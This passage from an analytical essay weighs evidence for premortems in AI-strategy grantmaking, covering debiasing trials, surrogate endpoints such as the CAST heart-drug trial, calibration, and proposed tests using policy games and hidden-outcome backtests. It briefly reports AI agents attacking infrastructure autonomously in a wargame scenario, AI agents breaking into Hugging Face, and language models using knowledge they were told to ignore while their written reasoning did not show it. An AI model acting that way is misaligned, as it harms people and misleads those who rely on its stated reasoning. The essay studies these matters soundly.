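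The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a short lecture on biases and then worked through a business case modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They answered questionnaires before and after the training, and both the analysts and the students showed less confirmation bias the second time. The analysts had shown less than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to national risks.

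Everyone received the training, so the researchers could not compare trained people with untrained ones. Half of each group answered the questionnaires in reverse order, which rules out the possibility that the second was easier. But people may improve with practice, or because they have just heard a lecture about the mistake the questions test. Heerma van Voss and colleagues recommend the training as a cheap way to improve risk analysis, partly because earlier research found benefits outside the classroom. They did not check whether the analysts' forecasts became more accurate.

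They also asked participants how biased they were compared with other people. Most thought they were less biased than average, and these opinions were unrelated to their test scores. That is a good reason not to evaluate a premortem by asking participants whether it improved their thinking.

Randomised trials of this kind are feasible. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 in education alone, with 10,941 participants. There have been far fewer trials of premortems, though a premortem takes no longer than a lesson.

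### Help from AI

Teams can now ask an AI system to suggest risks they have missed. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested this in ten workshops with 54 people. The teams listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and proposed ways to reduce the risks, a task similar to a premortem. Teams in six workshops considered a chatbot companion, and those in the other four considered a system for allocating donated kidneys.

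Teams with AI help produced 48 per cent more items for the chatbot and 22 per cent more for the kidney system, but much of the increase came from benefits and remedies. They listed 96 risks for the chatbot, against 80 from teams without AI help, and 46 against 42 for the kidney system. Independent raters found the AI-assisted teams' chatbot risks more plausible and more severe. They found those teams' kidney-system risks more specific to the product but no more plausible or severe.

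With so few workshops, one talkative team could account for much of the difference in numbers. The kinds of risk may matter more than how many were listed. The AI tended to suggest problems with what a model can or cannot do, while people thought more about long-term effects on whole systems. The foundation's main worry, that regulators and laboratories will come to treat a clean test as proof of safety, is the kind people thought more about. Participants also admitted they were less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short, so it seems sensible to introduce the AI after people have written their own lists and well before the meeting ends.

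Teams that used AI on the chatbot also became less anxious, more confident in their ability to assess risks, and more comfortable recommending the product to a friend. Govers and colleagues count these changes as an improvement, whereas Veinott and her colleagues counted reduced confidence in a plan as a benefit of the premortem. Confidence in one's ability to assess risks is not quite the same as confidence in a plan, but neither experiment checked whether the change in confidence was justified.

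AI models can also use structured techniques by themselves. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 988 cases from documents such as accident investigations and research papers. They removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to suggest explanations worth investigating. Three models' explanations ranked above those drawn from the original documents. Giving models structured analytic techniques had mixed effects, depending on the model.

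Another AI model judged the suggestions by comparing them on qualities such as insight, breadth and use of evidence, so a model could do well without naming the true cause. The design would still suit premortems. A researcher could take old plans whose results are known, remove everything written afterwards, and count how many of the real failures a person or a model predicts. The case must not appear in the model's training data, which rules out most famous failures.

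### The link each study tested

For ACH, an accurate explanation counts in this table as a risk found.

| Study | Link tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Risks found | About 30% more reasons, of unknown quality |
| EFCOG | Risks found | 1,232 risks, with no comparison group |
| Gallop and colleagues | Risks found; plan changed, on paper | Better risks and better changes than brainstorming |
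| Gandhi and colleagues | Plan changed | No difference in action taken |
| Field exercises with 52 cadets | Outcome improved | Fewer fouls, in the same time |
| Veinott and colleagues; Keysor and colleagues | None (confidence) | Lower confidence in the plan |
| ACH trial with 50 analysts | Risks found | No gain in accuracy |
| Karvetski and Mandel | None (consistency) | No gain from ACH |
| Dhami and colleagues | None (use of evidence) | ACH's layout did no better than plain text |
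| Heerma van Voss and colleagues | None (bias scores) | Less bias after training, with no untrained group |
| Govers and colleagues | Risks found | More risks with AI help, and better ones mainly for the chatbot |
| Zhong and colleagues | Risks found, as judged by an AI model | Mixed effects from structured techniques |

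## Whether proxy outcomes from other fields carry over to AI strategy

Except for the exercises with army cadets, these trials did not test whether changed plans led to better outcomes. A funder that adopts premortems because of these trials is treating a proxy outcome, such as a longer list of risks, as evidence of fewer backfires. This works only if the proxy tracks the real outcome both in the field where researchers measured it and in AI strategy.

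Medicine has the most experience with whether a proxy tracks the real outcome. Doctors call such proxies surrogate endpoints, and use them when the outcome they care about, often death, takes too long or costs too much to measure. The record is mixed, and *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes a success and a failure. US regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it affected blood glucose, and two years later results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. They approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced visible plaque in the brain, but it turned out to have no benefit for patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

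### Prentice's criteria

A proxy that merely correlates with the outcome is not good enough for Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He reserves the word "surrogate" for a measure that can replace the outcome in a test: if the treatment has no effect on the measure, it has no effect on the outcome, and vice versa. He turns this into two criteria, which he states in terms of death rates over time. For a premortem and a yes-or-no backfire, they become:

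- P(backfire | risks listed) ≠ P(backfire)
- P(backfire | risks listed, method used) = P(backfire | risks listed)

The upper line means that the length of the list helps predict backfire. The lower line is much more demanding. It means that once an evaluator knows how many risks a team listed, knowing whether the team held a premortem doesn't improve the prediction. For example, a plan with 25 listed risks must be equally likely to backfire whether a premortem produced the list or a careful team wrote it unprompted. If the premortem also took up an afternoon that the staff would have spent checking references, the proxy fails, because the length of the list doesn't reflect that part of the premortem's effect.

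Prentice's main example shows how hard this is to satisfy. Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. Their definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis had almost no risk of dying of breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet. A foundation that counted only "serious" risks would have the same trouble. A strict definition would leave out risks that look modest but turn out to matter, and a loose one would include trivial ones.

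A proxy's validity also depends on which treatments researchers are comparing. Prentice thought that blood pressure might work as a proxy when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, even if longer lists of risks meant safer plans when staff wrote them by hand, they may not when an AI system can add twenty risks without anyone thinking harder.

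Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about proxy outcomes. He cited a large trial whose participants lowered their blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less, but whose deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected.

### The CAST trial

The best-known example of a failed proxy came from a trial of heart drugs, a few months after Prentice's article came out. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Regulators had approved drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and it seemed natural that these drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

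The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients to see whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), they did so in 1,727 patients, or 75 per cent. The researchers then randomly assigned only those patients to stay on a drug or take a placebo, so the proxy had improved in everyone who entered the comparison. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

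In the final count of the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, yet irregular heartbeats killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

The two groups had similar numbers of non-fatal problems, such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, so doctors who had also tracked these early signs would still have missed the danger. The researchers could not explain how the drugs killed people, so studying the mechanism more carefully might not have helped either. They discovered the harm by randomising about 1,500 people and counting deaths within a year, neither of which an AI funder can do.

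### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called it a "surrogate paradox" when a treatment improves the proxy and the proxy benefits the outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. For example, fluoride treatment for osteoporosis made bones denser but led to more fractures (*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*).

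A method for preventing backfire could mislead evaluators in much the same way. Suppose careful teams list 30 risks and 10 per cent of their plans backfire, while hasty teams list 10 risks and 30 per cent of their plans backfire. A new method adds 15 risks to every list, but most are minor. Discussing them leaves less time for the one risk that matters, so the backfire rate rises by two percentage points.

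| | Risks listed | Plans that backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty teams without the method | 10 | 30% |
| Hasty teams with the method | 25 | 32% |
| Careful teams without the method | 30 | 10% |
| Careful teams with the method | 45 | 12% |

Careful teams list more risks than hasty teams, and their backfire rate is lower by one percentage point for each extra risk. An evaluator who relied on this correlation would expect a method that adds 15 risks to a team's list to lower its backfire rate by 15 points. That would take hasty teams from 30 per cent to 15, but careful teams to an impossible minus 5 per cent. Careful teams do well because they think hard about their plans, which also makes their lists longer. The method lengthens the list without making teams think harder, so the correlation is a poor guide to its effect.

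An evaluator who checked the correlation again would not find the mistake, because among teams that use the method, those with longer lists still have fewer backfires. To find the harm, the evaluator would have to compare backfire rates with and without the method. If half the teams are careful, the method raises the overall rate from 20 to 22 per cent. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting that rise would take about 6,500 decisions in each group, whereas the longer lists would be obvious after a few meetings.

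The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging this danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out. They translate easily to premortems:

- Might the method do harm by a route that bypasses the proxy? A premortem takes time, and a leaked list of fears could help the plan's opponents.
- Might something else explain why the proxy goes with good outcomes? A team's carefulness could explain both long lists and safe plans.
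- Might the method improve the proxy in different cases from those where the proxy matters? A premortem could add many risks to a simple research grant but few to a campaign for a law, where an overlooked risk would be more costly.

An evaluator who can answer "probably not" to all three questions has some reason to trust the proxy. That answer is hard to defend for any of the three questions when the proxy is the number of risks listed.

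Even in medicine, people often use proxies without checking that they track the outcomes they stand for. The strongest evidence for a proxy comes from randomised trials in which the treatments' effects on the proxy match their effects on the outcome. Observational evidence that the two go together is weaker, and a plausible mechanism is weaker still. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 37 proxies in British appraisals of cancer drugs. Randomised trials supported 11 of them, 7 had observational evidence, 12 rested on clinical opinion and 7 had no supporting evidence. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports that Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for analyses that pooled the trials behind non-cancer proxies accepted by US regulators, and found none for 59 per cent of them.

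Researchers can also reject a proxy too quickly. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) simulated cancer screening trials in which advanced cancer was, by design, a valid proxy for deaths. The trials detected an effect on advanced cancer 76 per cent of the time but an effect on deaths only 37 per cent of the time, because deaths are rarer. So a single trial that improves the proxy without a significant change in the outcome does not show that the proxy is bad. CAST was different because deaths rose significantly.

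### Risks listed and confidence lowered

One study of training measured something close to both of these proxies, along with a decision that had a right answer. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) had business students in Paris spend 80 to 100 minutes on a computer game that teaches players to look for evidence against their own ideas. In a separate class, the students decided whether a motor-racing team should race on a cold day despite the risk of engine failure. The engine was almost certain to fail, but students could see this only by comparing two graphs. Of the students who had not yet been trained, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of those who had.

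The students also wrote down their reasons for and against racing. The reasons against are the closest thing here to a list of risks, and trained students gave only slightly more of them (1.23 on average, against 1.08, not a significant difference). The number of reasons in favour fell from 2.07 to 1.45. An evaluator who counted only the risks would have concluded that the training had no effect. The students may have written these reasons to justify a choice they had already made, but that can also happen with a premortem list.

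A risk count can therefore fail to identify a useful method or make a harmful one look useful. Checking whether the list includes harms that later occurred would be more informative, but evaluators would again have to wait a long time for results.

Trained students were also less confident in their decisions, which could have explained why fewer of them raced. Sellier and colleagues tested this by adding confidence to their statistical model, which is close to checking Prentice's stricter criterion. Training cut the odds of racing by about 45 per cent before the adjustment and about 41 per cent after it, so lower confidence accounted for little of the benefit. An exercise that lowered confidence without teaching anything might have produced no benefit, and might even have worsened the judgment of students who were not overconfident to begin with.

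### Calibration

In 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, proposed that researchers judge attempts to improve decisions by calibration, meaning how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. When a well-calibrated person is 80 per cent sure of things, about 80 per cent of them turn out to be true. Calibration is a better measure than lowered confidence because it penalises excessive doubt as well as excessive certainty.

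Training can also change calibration. In one forecasting tournament, an hour of instruction halved overconfidence, and the effect lasted into the following year. But when David Mandel and a colleague trained intelligence analysts, the overconfident ones improved on estimation tasks, while the underconfident ones became more underconfident on some tasks.

The Behavioural Insights Team acknowledges that calibration cannot make up for bad data or bad incentives, and that good forecasting also requires telling likely events from unlikely ones. The second limit is serious for a funder, who has to choose between grants. Suppose 20 of 100 grants will backfire. A staff member who gives every grant a 20 per cent chance of backfiring is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the funder choose. A colleague gives 20 grants a 60 per cent chance, and 12 of them backfire, and gives the other 80 a 10 per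 cent chance, and 8 of them backfire. The colleague is equally well calibrated, but most of the grants that backfire are among the 20 they rated as riskier.

An organisation's average calibration can also mislead. The Behavioural Insights Team's staff do well on calibration tests partly because underconfident members offset overconfident ones. This offsetting doesn't help when a single overconfident person approves a grant.

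Choosing what to test people on is the larger problem. Staff can answer general knowledge questions and see their scores in minutes, but calibration on trivia may be weak evidence of calibration on grants. Expert bridge players are almost perfectly calibrated about bridge hands. In a study of over 1,500 diagnoses, doctors who were 80 per cent sure that a patient had pneumonia were right only about 20 per cent of the time, whereas American weather forecasters who gave an 80 per cent chance of rain were right 80 per cent of the time. The Behavioural Insights Team attributes the difference to feedback, since forecasters learn within hours whether it rained. AI funders get slower feedback than the doctors did. They can measure calibration on questions that resolve within a year, such as whether a laboratory will cite a test result, but should be wary of assuming that it extends to judging whether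 a grant backfired.

### Plans changed

A changed plan is closer to the final outcome than a longer list of risks or a shift in confidence. Staff can also record it easily by comparing drafts from before and after the premortem. But counting the changes does not measure whether they improved the plan. If a premortem persuades a foundation to drop three grants, the count is the same whether those grants were harmful or excellent.

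People can also make changes for show. If a foundation's board asked every team to report how its premortem had changed the plan, each team would find something to change. The academics' blind marks for usefulness in the torpedo trial dealt with both problems. Such marks are still a proxy, because the academics could be wrong about what would help, but they at least distinguish good changes from bad ones.

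### What transfer requires

Even if researchers showed that changes to engineering plans that look useful lead to fewer failures, a funder would still need to know whether the same is true of grants. Statisticians call this problem transportability, and medical researchers face it whenever they validate a proxy in one study and then use it alone in another.

The usual methods assume that the proxy has the same meaning in both places. If μ(s) is the average outcome among people whose proxy has the value s, they require, for treated and untreated people separately:

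μ(s) in the new study = μ(s) in the old study

In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao, Parast and colleagues (2026) call it "likely unrealistic" to assume that the link between a proxy and an outcome stays the same in a new study, since patients and the way doctors give a treatment differ between studies. They therefore ask how much the link could change before a treatment that improves the proxy did harm. They simulate many versions of the link for the new study, each somewhat different from the old one, and calculate the share in which the treatment makes the outcome worse.

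Premortems give a rough example of how much less useful a method could be in AI strategy than in another field before it did net harm. Suppose that in engineering, 70 per cent of the changes a premortem prompts make a plan better and 30 per cent make it worse, by equal amounts. In AI strategy, the share of helpful changes could then fall by 20 points before premortems began to do net harm. If a bad change did twice as much harm as a good change did good, two thirds of the changes would have to help for the method to break even, so a fall of less than four points would be enough.

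Nobody knows how much the link between a proxy and the outcome varies across fields. Hsiao and Parast estimate that variation from several earlier studies that measured both. With only one such study, researchers have to assume the amount of variation. Premortems barely have even one such study, since the trial with cadets counted fouls in field exercises.

A newer approach tries to correct for differences between the two groups of patients. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume that similar patients respond alike everywhere and that only the mix of patients changes, so they can give more weight to patients in the old study who resemble the new ones. As a precaution, their method gives the proxy little or no weight when the data cannot rule out that the proxy and the outcome move in opposite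 directions. They tested the method on a proxy very close to its outcome, using the change in kidney function after 18 months to predict the change after two years. A funder could similarly reweight business projects by size or complexity, but reweighting cannot make up for kinds of cases that are missing from the old data.

### Training that carried over

The study of business students is also some of the better evidence that training in one setting can improve decisions in another. The training game was about a missing neighbour and corporate fraud. Different staff ran the game and the racing case, and nobody told the students that the two were connected. Students who worked on the case at least 43 days after the training did not do significantly worse than those who worked on it within 11 days.

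However, the students chose when to train, so they were not randomly assigned. Better decision-makers may have signed up early. The trained group scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, although the training might have caused that. Sellier and colleagues then compared only the 50 students who trained within a day of the case, before or after, and found a larger gap, with 50 per cent of the trained students choosing to race against 85.7 per cent of the untrained. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but with so few students the size of the gap is very uncertain. Across the whole study, most trained students still made the wrong choice.

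Few studies have looked for effects like this outside the laboratory. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. Of the 32 that tried to change how people think, as a premortem does, 5 took place in the field. Only 2 of the 100 studied group decisions.

### Where AI strategy differs

In AI strategy, other people react to a decision, whereas the answer to a classroom exercise stays the same whatever the student decides. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes companies that respond to AI rules by dividing up their systems to stay below a legal threshold, or by moving some functions to other countries. The foundation's condition on how its testing organisation words results could fail similarly if laboratories turned to a tester with no such condition. A torpedo does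 not react when engineers correct a fault, so a change that experts rate as useful is probably more likely to work in engineering than in politics.

Paz argues that lessons from research on university dropouts carry over to AI governance, because students and companies both adapt to rules, and small changes can have large effects in both settings. He does not test this claim, and the lessons he wants to carry over are mostly working principles, such as simulating how people will respond to a policy before adopting it. Even if both systems are complex and adaptive, the same intervention may have different effects in each.

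Everyone involved in CAST agreed that a death was a bad outcome, but in AI strategy informed people can disagree about whether the same change makes a plan better, as the dispute over RLHF showed. Reviewers' usefulness ratings therefore partly reflect their own views on AI.

The harms also come through politics and competition, so one organization's decision can affect others, whereas one patient's heart drug does not affect other patients. If a premortem leads one funder to put strict conditions on a grant, other funders may copy them, and laboratories may stop working with outside testers. The method could then help the first funder that used it but do harm once ten had adopted it. Similarly, a premortem that persuades a careful laboratory to delay a model might improve that laboratory's plan but let a less careful rival take the lead.

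The best argument for transfer is that people in AI strategy behave like people in other fields. Across several hundred studies that the Behavioural Insights Team cites, people were on average 15 percentage points more confident than they were accurate. Researchers have found overconfidence among doctors, stock analysts and sports commentators, and in very different countries. It would be surprising if AI funders were exempt, especially since they get feedback so slowly. Junior staff at a foundation presumably hesitate to criticise a plan that the director likes, as Klein's software developer did.

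This argument is strong for the early links in the chain, because whether people voice their doubts in a premortem and then revise the plan depends mainly on the people in the room. The similarity of human minds is much weaker evidence that the revised plan will lead to a better outcome, since that depends on laboratories, regulators and rivals. Even for the early links, the foundation should check whether its own staff tend to be overconfident or too cautious, since a method that corrects overconfidence could make cautious people drop good grants.

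### Which proxies can rule a method out

The number of plans a method changes can rule it out in AI strategy without evidence from another field, because the reasoning is arithmetic. A method can affect the backfire rate only through what people do differently because of it. If it changes 4 plans in every 100, it can prevent at most 4 backfires in every 100 plans, however many risks it uncovers. To halve a backfire rate of 20 per cent, it must change at least 10 plans in every 100, and far more if most of the changes don't prevent backfires. The count must include plans that the funder dropped and projects that staff monitored more closely afterwards, but exclude changes they would have made anyway.

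A poor result on the other three proxies would not rule out a method in this way. The business students made better choices without listing significantly more risks, and a premortem could reveal one fatal flaw without changing anyone's general calibration or confidence. Poor calibration results would still be a warning, particularly if staff became more doubtful about grants without forecasting more accurately.

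To support a method, a funder needs evidence that the changes it prompted were good. The best available proxy is probably the share of changes that outside reviewers judge to be improvements, without knowing whether a premortem prompted them. Forecasts about AI strategy could add evidence if staff who used the method became both better calibrated and better at telling which grants would run into trouble. The reviewers should include people who know how laboratories, lobbyists and rival funders would respond, since those responses are the most likely reason for a change that looks sensible on paper to fail.

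## Tests that could be run, and how much evidence is enough

Researchers have so far tested premortems on torpedoes, swine flu plans and basketball predictions. They could test them on AI strategy itself in at least three ways: in policy games, on past decisions whose outcomes they hide, and on grants that a funder is about to make.

### Teams in AI policy games

In a policy game, people play officials or executives in an invented crisis and decide what to do. The think tank RAND runs a series of these games about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the US president's national security advisers. A cyberattack has hijacked cars, drones and water systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is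 behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own.

In this scenario, a response can backfire if the team blames the wrong culprit. Players favoured very different and conflicting responses depending on whom they blamed. If a team blames China and mobilises around Taiwan, but the culprit is a rogue AI, the team will find it harder to get the Chinese cooperation it needs. A premortem before the first recommendation might help the team notice this danger.

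To test whether premortems make plans less likely to backfire, researchers could randomly assign people who work on AI policy to teams of five. Every team would read the same briefing and draft a plan. Half the teams would then hold a short premortem, while the others spent the same amount of time discussing their plan however they liked, so that extra time could not explain any difference. Before the first session, the researchers would write down rules for deciding whether a plan backfires or succeeds in this scenario. Referees who did not know which teams had held premortems would then use those rules to judge the plans. If half the plans backfired without a premortem and a quarter with one, the researchers would need 58 teams in each group, or 580 people in total, to detect the difference.

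Researchers have already run randomised games, though the best documented one was less than half this size. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams for a game about a crisis near Taiwan, and randomly varied what each team heard about a new AI weapon and about China's response. The Center for Strategic and International Studies also ran crisis games as a randomised trial in early 2023, according to its *Algorithmic Stability*. RAND has the most practice with AI scenarios. Girven, who works on its games, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. A session with 15 players could supply three teams, so 39 such sessions would supply enough teams.

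The existing runs cannot answer the question, because they had no control group and RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between them. War on the Rocks, a website about defence, describes small runs with uncontrolled variables as the norm in wargaming.

Recruiting suitable players also looks possible. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to build advanced AI, ran 43 times between 2020 and 2024 under three facilitators. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) notes that its players came largely by word of mouth from groups interested in AI strategy and AI risk. That selection is a drawback for a study of governments, but an AI funder would want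 to know how people in these groups behave.

The games would need some rewriting, because a test of backfire has to measure the consequences of players' actions. In the Taiwan game, a team's choices in the first move had no effect on the second, and RAND also writes its second turn in advance. Such games record what people decide but not what their decisions lead to. *Wargames as Data* (2023) treats this as part of a three-way trade-off between analytical usefulness, realism and engaging play. A one-sided game is easier to analyse, but it mutes the consequences of the players' actions.

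The main flaw of this test is that somebody has to decide the game's consequences, so a simulated backfire is the referee's opinion about what would have happened. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how unstable such opinions can be. AI judges ruled on 378 actions from nine games about the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, with the dice rolls held fixed. Rerunning a judge changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when it could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the number freely. If the typical ruling of a judge that sets the number freely were right, its random variation would still raise the number of teams needed in each group from 58 to about 84.

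Epstein points out that a stable ruling can still be wrong. A strict rulebook removes the randomness, but it covers only the harms its writers thought of, so a team whose premortem found a new harm would get no credit. The researchers could ask several experts with opposed views to write rulebooks and check whether premortems help under every rulebook.

Another way to avoid referees is to let a formula decide the outcome. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people raced each other by choosing between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. In their main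 analysis of 338 people, they found no difference. This shows that registering predictions guards against fitting a neat story to the results afterwards, but a premortem would find very little in a choice between two options.

AI systems could also play the teams, at far lower cost. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with three OpenAI models. They found that the simulated players kept up a "farcical harmony", and that describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Those models are now old, but any simulated players would need to hold back some doubts to be useful, because a premortem is supposed to help people voice doubts they were holding back.

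A good result from human teams would show that a premortem changes AI policy plans in ways that avoid the harms experts expect. It would be weaker evidence that those experts are right about laboratories and governments. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, similarly argues that simulating regulation is valuable for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction.

### Past decisions with the outcomes hidden

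A test on past decisions could use actual outcomes instead of the referee's opinion. Researchers could collect 60 old decisions about technology, some of which went badly and some well, and build a file for each from documents written before the decision. Reviewers would read the files and list possible harms, half of them using a premortem and half simply writing down the risks they saw. Judges would then compare each list with the harms that occurred, without knowing which method had produced the list.

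This test would show whether premortems find real harms more often than ordinary thinking does. The decisions that went well would show how many alarms each method raises about good plans. The test would not show whether anybody would have acted on the warnings or whether acting on them would have helped.

The main flaw in testing a method on past cases is leakage, which is when knowledge of what happened later gets into the test. Anyone who works on AI strategy knows what followed the release of ChatGPT, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest they could not set this knowledge aside if asked. Human reviewers would therefore need obscure cases. Language models can review hundreds of case files in a day, but their training data covers even the obscure cases.

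The simplest remedy is to tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. The models did much better on the earlier events, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 per cent of the gap. About 98 per cent of their written reasoning did not refer to events after the date they were given, so it gave little sign that they were still using knowledge of those events.

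The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues looked at questions from the end of 2024. A DeepSeek model whose training data ran to January 2025 had an average error score of 0.136 on them (lower is better), against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024. On questions that neither model could have known about, their scores were similar. The instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap on business questions, but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics. Famous AI strategy decisions are probably more like the politics and geopolitics questions.

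Leakage may help one method more than the other, in which case it would not cancel out of the comparison. A premortem prompt states that the plan has failed and asks why, which is well suited to making the model recall how the plan actually failed. Li and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step, with no instruction about dates, made their forecasts worse on events covered by their training data and better on events that were not. The wording of a prompt can therefore change how much a model relies on memory, and a premortem could win the comparison only because it prompts more recall.

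Later facts can leak in through search results as well as the model's memory. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to dates before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Filters help, but *OracleProto* (2026) found that 1.37 per cent of search results still stated later facts after filtering. If leaks were independent, a reviewer who read 50 such results for one case would have about a 50 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak.

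Even the choice of cases can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the answer is being graded in 2025 can infer that it must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. If a researcher collects only decisions that backfired, a reviewer who always predicts backfire will be right every time. The researcher also should not ask about specific harms, such as whether a laboratory quoted a test result in its publicity, because nobody would have thought to ask that unless it had happened.

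The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the decision. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models, with cutoffs in each year from 2013 to 2024. Those years include the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic and the release of ChatGPT. But each model is tiny by current standards, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and is probably too small to write a useful premortem.

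Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a larger model of this kind, with 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913. They had to remove library stamps and other modern additions to old books, and to build their own instruction-following examples, because examples written by a modern AI would have brought in modern ideas. Their model answered 43 per cent of a set of easy science questions correctly, while a modern model little more than half its size answered 77 per cent correctly. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained an even larger model on text from before 1931, but according to Luo and colleagues it could name the US president of 1936.

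So far, the models that know least about the future are also poor at reasoning about it. Researchers can instead correct for some of the leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) estimates how much knowledge of later events lowers a model's average error, adjusting for question difficulty. Such an estimate could correct the overall score for a set of decisions, but it would not show which warnings came from memory.

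Leakage is impossible if the outcome does not exist yet. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) asked models about 30 Kickstarter technology projects that had launched after the models' training ended and were still raising money, so nobody could look up how much they would raise. A researcher could do the same with AI grants announced this month by running premortems on them now, sealing the lists and opening them in 2029. But the researcher would have to wait for the outcomes, which using old decisions with hidden outcomes was meant to avoid.

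### Grants a funder is about to make

A funder could go further and test a method on its own grants. Suppose it reviews every grant above $10 million, because skipping review would be reckless, and none below $1 million, because those grants rarely do enough harm to justify the time. For each grant in between, it tosses a coin to decide whether the plan gets a premortem and an outside review.

Before the toss, the grantmaker writes down the most likely harms, the chance of each by a fixed date, and a stopping condition, meaning an observable event that would make the funder suspend or end the grant. For the testing organisation, that event might be two of the five largest laboratories citing a clean result as proof of safety. Two or three years later, assessors record what went wrong without knowing which grants had a review. The funder also counts the weeks of delay, the changes to each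 plan and the grants it dropped.

Stopping conditions are useful even without a trial. In the European exercises, officials who had not agreed when to call an AI incident a national crisis spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding. A foundation without a stopping condition could lose months to similar debate after seeing laboratories misuse its grantee's results.

Public research funders already run experiments like this. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, set up a unit in 2024 to study how science works and how best to fund it. UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit* reports that the unit tests UKRI's funding processes with large randomised trials and "shadow experiments". In a typical shadow experiment, reviewers assess proposals by a new procedure that doesn't affect the awards. UKRI is also expanding a scheme in which applicants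 review one another's proposals, after promising trials, and exploring AI-assisted assessment, starting with a retrospective trial. These experiments don't test premortems, but they show that a large funder can experiment on its own decisions.

The main flaw is that an AI funder makes too few grants of this size. If it made 60 a year, it would have 90 in each group after three years. That would be enough to detect a fall in the backfire rate from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent, but a realistic improvement would be too small to detect. The funder could learn more about how good the changes were, about the delays, and about the good plans that people abandoned. Several funders could also agree on one procedure and pool their results.

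The review may also affect grants that never had one. A grantmaker who learns from one premortem that laboratories misuse test results will remember this when writing the next plan. Asking everybody to write down likely harms is already a partial review, so the trial would measure only what a full review adds. Both problems make the method look less effective than it is.

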